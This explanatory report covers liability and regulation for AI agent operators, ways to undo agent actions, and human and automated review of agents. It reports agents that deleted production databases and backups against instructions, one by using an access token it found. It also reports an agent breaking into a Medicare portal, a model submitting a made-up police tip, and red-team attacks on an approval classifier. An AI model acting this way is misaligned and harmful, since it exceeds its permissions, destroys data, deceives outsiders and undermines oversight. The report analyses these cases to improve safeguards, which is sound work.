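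Mayors seem to have learned from their neighbours too. In places with local media, each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. One activist reported on a blog that the mayor of a nearby town left in a small plane after the radio announced another mayor's arrest.

Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the possible causes, and attributed 72% of the fall to fear of legal penalties. In the same model, raising those penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 9.3% among mayors in their second and last term, and by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who also risk losing re-election. The near-equal figures for penalties and second-term audits are roughly what Becker's condition predicts, but they come from simulations.

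The audits didn't reduce mismanagement, such as badly filled-in forms or poorly stored medicine. Mayors can choose to steal less, but they can't prevent their staff's mistakes simply by deciding to. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption*, Ferrali and Kim found that the same audits brought little short-run improvement among the municipalities' permanent officials, although they also face severe penalties under Brazilian law. Managerial practices improved for four years, but only in very corrupt municipalities.

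### Paying for harm or following rules beforehand

A government can make firms pay for the harm they cause, which is liability, or tell them beforehand what precautions to take, which is regulation. The market access rule that required Knight Capital to have trading limits is regulation, while a lawsuit by a customer who lost money would be an example of liability. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine which works better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether the firm might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to run.

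These factors give very different answers for a large bank, a small company that runs an AI agent, and someone who runs an agent anonymously:

| Factor | Large bank | Small company | Anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Knows its own systems better than a regulator does | May know less than the developer of the model | May know the risk, but nobody can question them |
| Ability to pay | Can pay for most harms | Can pay only up to its assets | Has no assets that a court can find |
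| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Low if victims notice the harm | Higher, since it may close first | Very high |
| Administrative cost | Moderate, since supervisors already visit | High for each firm, because there are so many | Tracing may cost more than the harm |

Making banks liable works well for harms that customers notice. British payment firms, for example, tightened their checks on new accounts ahead of the rule that makes them share the cost of refunding fraud victims. Liability works badly for money laundering, where victims rarely know which bank to sue, so governments rely on regulation instead.

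Suppose the small company has $200,000 and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage. A $20,000 safeguard would remove the danger. The expected damage is $50,000 a year, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company can lose no more than $200,000, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year and it won't buy the safeguard. A rule requiring the safeguard would correct this, if the regulator knows enough to choose the right one.

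Neither method reaches the anonymous operator directly. A government can only put duties on someone it can find, such as the company that rents out the computers or handles the payments. That company may then refuse honest customers who have good reasons for privacy.

Regulators often know too little about a risk, and liability is too weak a deterrent when firms can't pay damages or are never sued. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. For the small company, the regulator could require a few basic safeguards, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company a reason to address dangers the regulator hadn't thought of.

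### What makes an operator accountable

To hold an operator accountable, a court needs its name and address. If an agent acts through a customer's account, the records should identify both the customer and the company that runs the agent, or each will blame the other.

Logs can lower the penalty that deterrence requires. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 100 times, gaining $1,000 each time, and each violation has a 2% chance of discovery. The chance that someone discovers at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If investigators must discover each violation separately to punish it, each fine must exceed $50,000. If one discovery leads them to a complete log of all 100, a fine of about $1,150 for each is enough. A guilty operator would then have a reason to delete the log, so the penalty for missing records has to be at least as high as the penalty for the violations they would have revealed.

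Someone inside the firm also needs a clear duty to prevent the harm. Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can punish managers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their area. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, many of them couldn't use their accounts. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly checking that the main supplier was ready.

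That fine was much smaller than the £48.65 million TSB had to pay, but it fell on someone who could have delayed the move. Shareholders bear most of a company's fine, and the managers who took the risk may have left with their bonuses. Personal liability reduces that problem, but it is fair only if the manager can refuse to launch a system or can switch it off. Otherwise it can make a scapegoat of someone who had the title but not the power to stop the system.

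Finally, the operator needs enough money or insurance to pay. An insurer that covered the small company's full $5 million would have to charge at least $50,000 a year, but could charge much less to companies with the $20,000 safeguard. The small company would then buy the safeguard. If the insurer charges everyone the same, however, insurance reduces the cost of being careless.

### Who answers for an AI agent

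Courts and lawmakers have so far mostly rejected the idea that a company can blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for it.

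California has put a similar principle into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault, and the victim still has to prove the case.

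Responsibility may also extend to the company that supplies the software. Workday sells programs that employers use to screen job applicants. In 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let a nationwide age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated. If suppliers have to pay, they will have a reason to test their products across all the employers that use them, which a single employer could hardly do.

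The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, though they must normally prove that the product was defective. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume a defect, which gives companies a reason to keep good logs. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whose AI agent made a bad trade. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

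### Accidents and harms too large to pay for

A fine punishes the operator, and the software changes only if the operator changes it. Byrd's trading agent avoided spoofing because he had reduced its reward for suspicious trades. Fining the agent's owner would not have affected the agent until the owner retrained it or turned it off.

Punishment can prevent accidents only by making people take more care, so it can't do much about dangers they don't see. Knight Capital's trading loss was nearly 40 times its fine from the SEC, so the firm already had a stronger financial reason to check its servers than any regulator could have given it. But its managers hadn't foreseen the danger. A rule requiring a second technician to check every installation would probably have done more to prevent the loss than the threat of a larger fine.

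The largest fine an operator can pay is everything it owns, *W*, so Becker's condition can hold only when *p* is greater than *G*/*W*. The small company with $200,000 saves $20,000 by skipping its safeguard, so its chance of punishment must be above 10%. Liability can't make it that high, because the company has to pay only if the accident happens, and the chance of that is 1%. A regulator could, without waiting for an accident, if it inspected one company in five every year and fined those without the safeguard everything they own. Few courts would approve such a fine for a missing safeguard. If they allowed $25,000, the regulator would have to catch more than 80% of offenders each year, and it might be cheaper to check for the safeguard before letting a company switch on its agent.

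## Which AI agent actions can be undone

Before letting a company switch on an AI agent, a regulator or insurer would want to know what the company can undo if the agent makes a mistake. An agent's language model acts by calling tools, such as commands that edit a file, charge a card or send an email. The model chooses a tool, a program runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. It may make dozens of calls before anyone looks at its work.

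Some actions can be undone completely. If an agent edits a file under version control (software that keeps every earlier version), a programmer can restore the old text exactly. Other actions need a second action that repairs most of the damage. For example, a refund cancels a charge, though the shop may lose a fee. Some actions are irreversible. A correction can't make a customer forget an email, a new password can't retrieve files that someone copied using the old one, and nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup.

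The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. For example, deleting a database matters much less if a good copy exists elsewhere. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends classifying actions before the agent runs and requiring explicit permission for any that have no counter-action.

### Snapshots, logs and sagas

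A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it is simple but erases every change made since. Engineers can recover those changes from an append-only log, which has an entry for each change and lets programs add entries but not alter or delete old ones. If an agent wipes a table at 14:07, engineers can restore the midnight snapshot and replay the log up to 14:06.

Neither method works outside the company's own systems. For actions that involve other companies or people, engineers use a saga, an idea that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. Each step in a saga has a counter-action, called a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the counter-actions for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

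Suppose a shop's agent handles an order for a €400 phone:

| Step | Action | Counter-action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the customer's card €400 | Refund €400 |
| 2 | Email her that the phone will arrive tomorrow | Email a correction |
| 3 | Reserve the phone in the warehouse | Release the phone |

The third step fails because someone else has just bought the last phone. The software sends the correction and then refunds the €400. The customer has her money back, but she may already have read the first email and cancelled an order at another shop.

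The shop could avoid this by reserving the phone first and sending the email last. But an agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so programmers can't always set the order in advance.

Counter-actions can also fail. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the customer was paid, and trying again may pay her twice. Engineers therefore give each request a unique number so that the payment company can recognise and ignore a repeat.

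### From GoEX to later rollback systems

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to let agents act first and have people review the results. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to check the code that will produce it, much as tasting a cake is easier than judging it from the recipe. It concedes that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

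GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The model can write a reverse command, which the software tries out on a small mock database. This method lets other people keep working but relies on the model to write the right command. Alternatively, the software can keep the change provisional until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean undo but slows the database down.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. If a user asks the agent to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, it gets the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank.

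GoEX also records whether each reverse command worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". One such error is acceptable for a chat message but not for a company's only customer database. Patil and colleagues presented a design and released the software but didn't test how often its undo commands worked.

In 2025, SagaLLM automated sagas for agents. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on the language model to find the right counter-action for each step, so the model that made the mistake may also get the repair wrong. Rollback remains unusual in this field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

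In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent works on a shadow copy of the files, which replaces the real ones only if the whole task passes a set of checks. In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon undid the changes in about four milliseconds and left no differences behind. The restore command in Git, the most widely used version-control system, left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it ignored new files the agent had created. The interrupted work could resume in all 15 trials with Cordon, in none with Git's restore command, and in 12 with a more thorough Git clean-up, which didn't restore changed file permissions.

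*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on simulated retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. The paper's system finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with at most 7% for sagas and several other methods. Restoring a saved checkpoint and retrying did about as well, at 53%. The researchers chose the fault rate to stress the systems, so these figures don't predict how often agents would fail in normal use.

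### How agents deleted live data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live production database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development and production databases separate.

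PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, came closer to losing its data for good. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had found a long-lived access token (a digital key) on disk and used it to send the command, Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

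A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the token gave access to both. Backups like these can restore a table that someone damages by mistake, but they are lost if someone deletes the volume. A copy would be safer in a separate account that the agent has no key to.

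Railway already had a way to undo such a deletion. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on April 13, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. Railway did recover PocketOS's data, but a customer could hardly have counted on that. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

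Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Trying to undo a mistake can also cause a new one. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* that an agent trying to reverse an error mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

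Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues and rated 326 of them high or critical, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). More than 65% happened during bug fixing or setup, which are routine jobs. Like news reports, these figures don't show how common such failures are, because people don't file an issue when an agent does its work correctly.

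### Why a working undo can still leave damage

Restoring a system, even perfectly, does not undo effects outside it. If an agent lists a €400 phone for €40 by mistake, the shop can correct the price in seconds, but customers who bought at €40 may already have resold their phones. Knight Capital had the same problem with the traders on the other side of its orders.

Later work also comes to depend on the mistake. Suppose an agent corrupts a shop's customer records at noon and the shop takes 100 orders an hour. If staff notice at 12:10, restoring the noon snapshot erases about 17 orders, which they can probably enter again by hand. If they notice at 6 p.m., restoring it erases 600 orders, and some may have already gone to wrong addresses. With a log, staff can replay the good changes, but first they must work out which ones relied on the corrupted records. This is harder when several agents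 have changed the same data, because undoing one agent's work may require changing the others'.

Information is harder still to take back. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message could reveal the key to people who shouldn't have it. The company can delete the message and replace the key to prevent further use, but it can't take back anything that someone has already copied with the old key.

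### Holding actions back

If nobody can undo an action, the software can delay it. While the agent works, the software holds emails, payments and deletions in a queue, often called an outbox, and releases them only when the rest of the task has succeeded. In the phone order, the agent would get a reply that the email was queued. When the warehouse step failed, the software would discard the email. The customer would get her refund and would never have read a false promise.

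Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should have been held back because the task behind them had failed or been cancelled. Sagas let 400 of them through, and restoring a checkpoint let 200 through. Atomix held back all 500, as did two older methods once programmers had set them up for email. Every method delivered the 500 other emails that should have gone out.

The protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. When the researchers left emails misclassified, 300 of the 500 went out. Atomix also doesn't check the content of emails, so if a task runs without errors but an email quotes the wrong price, the email is still sent. And if a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after the first has taken effect.

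Cordon checks more of the content by tracking where information came from. It can block a message derived from a file that contains a secret, even if the secret doesn't appear in the message. Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, and an agent without protection completed the harmful action in all of them. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. Since the researchers designed both the tasks and the system, Cordon would probably do worse against risks they hadn't thought of. It also can't hold back or undo tool actions it can't observe.

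When Cordon requested approval for risky actions and always received it, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 23% longer. Preset policies granted the approvals in this experiment, so a person reading each request would probably have added much more time.

For some actions, even a short delay defeats the purpose. A trading agent can't hold an order for an hour, because the price will have changed. A deletion can usually wait for days with little downside beyond the storage used, unless the aim is to remove a leaked file. In the loss model from the Knight Capital case, a hold prevents the harm only if it lasts longer than the detection delay. Railway's 48-hour hold would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the outage, but it might not save an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year.

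### Whether reviewing afterwards is enough in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards will not satisfy this requirement if the actions are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company would then need ways to intervene while the agent is working, such as confirmation requests before high-impact actions and adjustable limits on what the agent may do alone.

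This is narrower than a general duty to approve irreversible actions. Article 14 requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", so the company decides through its risk assessment which actions need live oversight. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues' survey of agent types classifies recruitment agents, but not coding agents, as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

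Nannini and colleagues suggest limiting the delay by pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, while a manager decides whether a recruitment agent may reject an applicant, the agent could keep scheduling interviews with other applicants.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that rollbacks will work for agents. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and they argue that such a state may not exist after an agent has taken consequential, irreversible actions. In their view, Article 14 wrongly assumes that companies can halt agents and reverse the agents' actions. They also note that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require the companies that use the systems to implement them.

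Their doubt is justified for an agent that emails customers or moves money, but goes too far for one that only edits files. Cordon's tests show that software can restore files completely if it controls every change to them. A company can therefore make more of an agent's work reversible by keeping the agent inside such a system and giving it few ways to act outside.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes meeting Article 14 in a similar way, by having people arrange much of the oversight before the agent starts. It suggests that this duty could fall to the company using the agent, which is often best placed to do it because it usually decides which accounts the agent can reach and where to keep the backups.

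## Who reviews the work of AI agents, and how well

Good backups and restricted access limit what an agent can damage, but someone still has to judge what it does. The simplest method is for the agent to ask before it acts. Until August 2026 that was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before deleting a folder, for example, it showed the user the command and waited for them to approve or refuse it. This lets the user stop an action that nobody could undo.

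### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

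Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

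Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to its automated check, a classifier that judges each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The results overlap as follows:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

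Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits commercially if agents run longer without interruption. The setting was also artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own code. A programmer who might lose her own database would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted ones.

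The 89% figure is also incomplete without the share of harmless commands that the check wrongly blocks, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests the check is selective but doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to a method. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes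 to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm.

The exact size of the automated check's advantage is therefore uncertain. But a different group of users would be unlikely to reverse the result for obvious dangers, because the check stopped 800 commands that the testers missed, while the testers stopped only six that the check missed.

### A machine checks first and a person reviews the result

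On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making Claude Code's automated check the default on its individual and team plans. The check is a classifier that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude Code tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking for approval.

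The user now mostly sees finished work, often as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a programmer can examine before adding them to the main version. Her review can keep bad code out of that version, but it comes after the agent has already run the commands it used while writing the code.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how some of Anthropic's customers use this arrangement. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Across all Claude Code use, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

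Anthropic chose these customers, so their experience may be better than average. Yet they still individually approve actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the agent send emails or Slack messages without asking.

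There is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. But a user may reject a good plan because she has changed her mind, so the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans users catch.

A large pull request can also hide a small dangerous change, and reviewers have more pull requests to read. Among business customers that adopted the automated check, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers spend the same total time as before, they spend 20% less time on each one on average.

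### Finding the mistake in a failed run

If an agent's finished work is wrong, a reviewer has to find where the agent made the mistake. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well language models can find such mistakes. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handled tasks such as compensating a customer for late deliveries. The tasks contained traps, including an outdated refund policy and a second customer with the same name.

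The researchers collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each, in which an agent had failed and tended to fail again when it retried the task. Thirteen models each read the full record of every run, chose the step where a different action would have saved the run, and proposed one replacement action.

The software then restored the shop to its exact state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone. It did this five times. It also ran a placebo, restoring the same state five more times and repeating the agent's original action. The score, given in percentage points, is

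causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a reviewer who didn't understand any of the failures would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of them.

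In one run, the agent paid the right refunds but never sent the customer a complete email about them. Seven of the models replaced the email, and each scored +80 because the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model misdiagnosed the problem and changed one of the refunds instead. It scored −60 because the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five under the placebo.

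The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from +40 to +63. Its lead could be due to chance, since none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures were too hard for every model.

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were heading for success and didn't tell the supervisors which ones they were.

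OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it reviewed the 62 failed runs afterwards, but +30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models took both roles, and none showed a reliable difference between its two scores. Hindsight clearly helped one model, but the experiment doesn't show that later review is better in general.

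It does show that a company shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well the model explains past failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, prevented significantly more damage live than GPT-6.1 Sol. It also wrote more than eight times as much text at each decision, so a smaller model isn't necessarily a cheaper supervisor.

All the reviewers in these tests were models, so the scores don't measure how well people would do. The researchers also told the models that reviewed completed runs that each run had failed, whereas a programmer with 100 pull requests to read doesn't know which ones contain a mistake. The models therefore didn't have to notice that there was an error, which is often the hardest step.

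Repair was also unusually easy in the simulated shop because the software could take back every refund and even every email, which no real shop can do. The +51.3 is therefore evidence that models can often find a point where one change would have made a failed run succeed, but not that a company could repair half of its agents' failures after they had affected customers.

### How supervising agents can wear down the supervisor

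*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people least prepared for the moments when they are most needed.

They argue that a supervisor must know the task well, follow a plan with many steps and foresee what each action might cause, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. She therefore falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Because the agent now does the work, she also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill she needs to spot mistakes. Someone who learns the job with an agent may never acquire that skill.

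Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train new models on it, those models will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Fatigue would produce a drop like the testers' fall from 17% to 5%, though the people who had seen many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The evidence for lasting loss consists of users' own accounts, research into other kinds of automation, and an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. That finding is weak evidence about whether a programmer would notice a dangerous command.

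One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They are right that this is harder, but there are signs of adaptation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching for trouble instead of reading every request.

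Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers protect reviewers' skills by rotating them between tasks, having them regularly do the work without an agent, and asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together.

They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work, much as content moderation companies slip known cases into reviewers' queues. The results can also show roughly how many real errors get through. Suppose a company plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they find nine real errors as well, there were probably about 15 in total, and about six are still in the code. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could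 misuse the results in performance reviews.

### The case for machine-assisted review

The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents argues that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. If an agent like the one at Nuro acted every five seconds for seven hours overnight, it would take 5,040 actions. A person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 14 hours.

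Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Between those points, people can review work in batches with help from AI systems. Operators should relax approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable.

This division of labour is sensible, but it moves part of the problem to the machine doing the checking. The same report warns that nobody has verified that AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their operators intend. AI companies already use models to oversee other models internally, which makes it harder for their staff to understand how well the oversight works.

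An automated checker may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if one company trained both. Outside testers can find some of these. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

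A company can look for the remaining gaps by having people audit a random sample of the actions its checker allowed. The checker also needs a very low rate of false alarms, or reviewers will get more of them than they can handle, as happens in money-laundering monitoring.

### Two incidents that took weeks to notice

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and discovered harmful actions their agents had taken long before. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one case, whose dates appear in documents tabled in Australia's parliament. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

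OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

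OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

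The other case began on July 18, when Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a made-up report of having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

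Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", in the company's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on October 9. The Philadelphia police said their system had flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

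| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | June 19 | July 18 |
| Company aware | By August 12 | September 28 |
| Notice | September 10 (email to the agency) | October 9 (public report) |
| Detection delay | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Further delay before notice | At least 29 days | Up to 11 days |

Both companies had the records they needed to find the incident, but for weeks nobody searched them for it. Nobody outside the companies complained either. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no reason to think that a tip in the spam folder came from a machine. OpenAI was quicker to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but it still took a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

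Better monitoring would have shortened the detection delay in the Medicare case, but not the four weeks that OpenAI then took to tell Services Australia. During those weeks the agency didn't know its portal had a security hole, and anyone else who found the hole could have used it. A fixed deadline for notifying affected organisations would address that delay, provided the notice went to someone who would read it at once.

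The false tip did little damage, largely because a spam filter caught it. If a detective had spent ten weeks on it, a correction from Anthropic could not have recovered that time. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another new control, which monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both measures act before an agent can affect outsiders, who can't be expected to notice its errors.

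### What outside reviewers get to see

An agent that hides its conduct weakens any review that relies on its records. Anthropic itself reviewed the records of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found that the models had never tried to conceal evidence. That is reassuring, but it helps to have someone outside the company check its claims.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It worked from an unredacted copy, so it could check passages that the public can't read. Anthropic later gave it a revised version, and METR promised to update its review if changes in the new public version materially affected its opinions.

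OpenAI set a narrower task when it asked METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune, it asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, when much of what led to the breach took place. Their 91-page analysis doesn't cover the days that followed, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for those. Reviewers could better check how quickly a company notices what its agents have done if they could choose the dates themselves.
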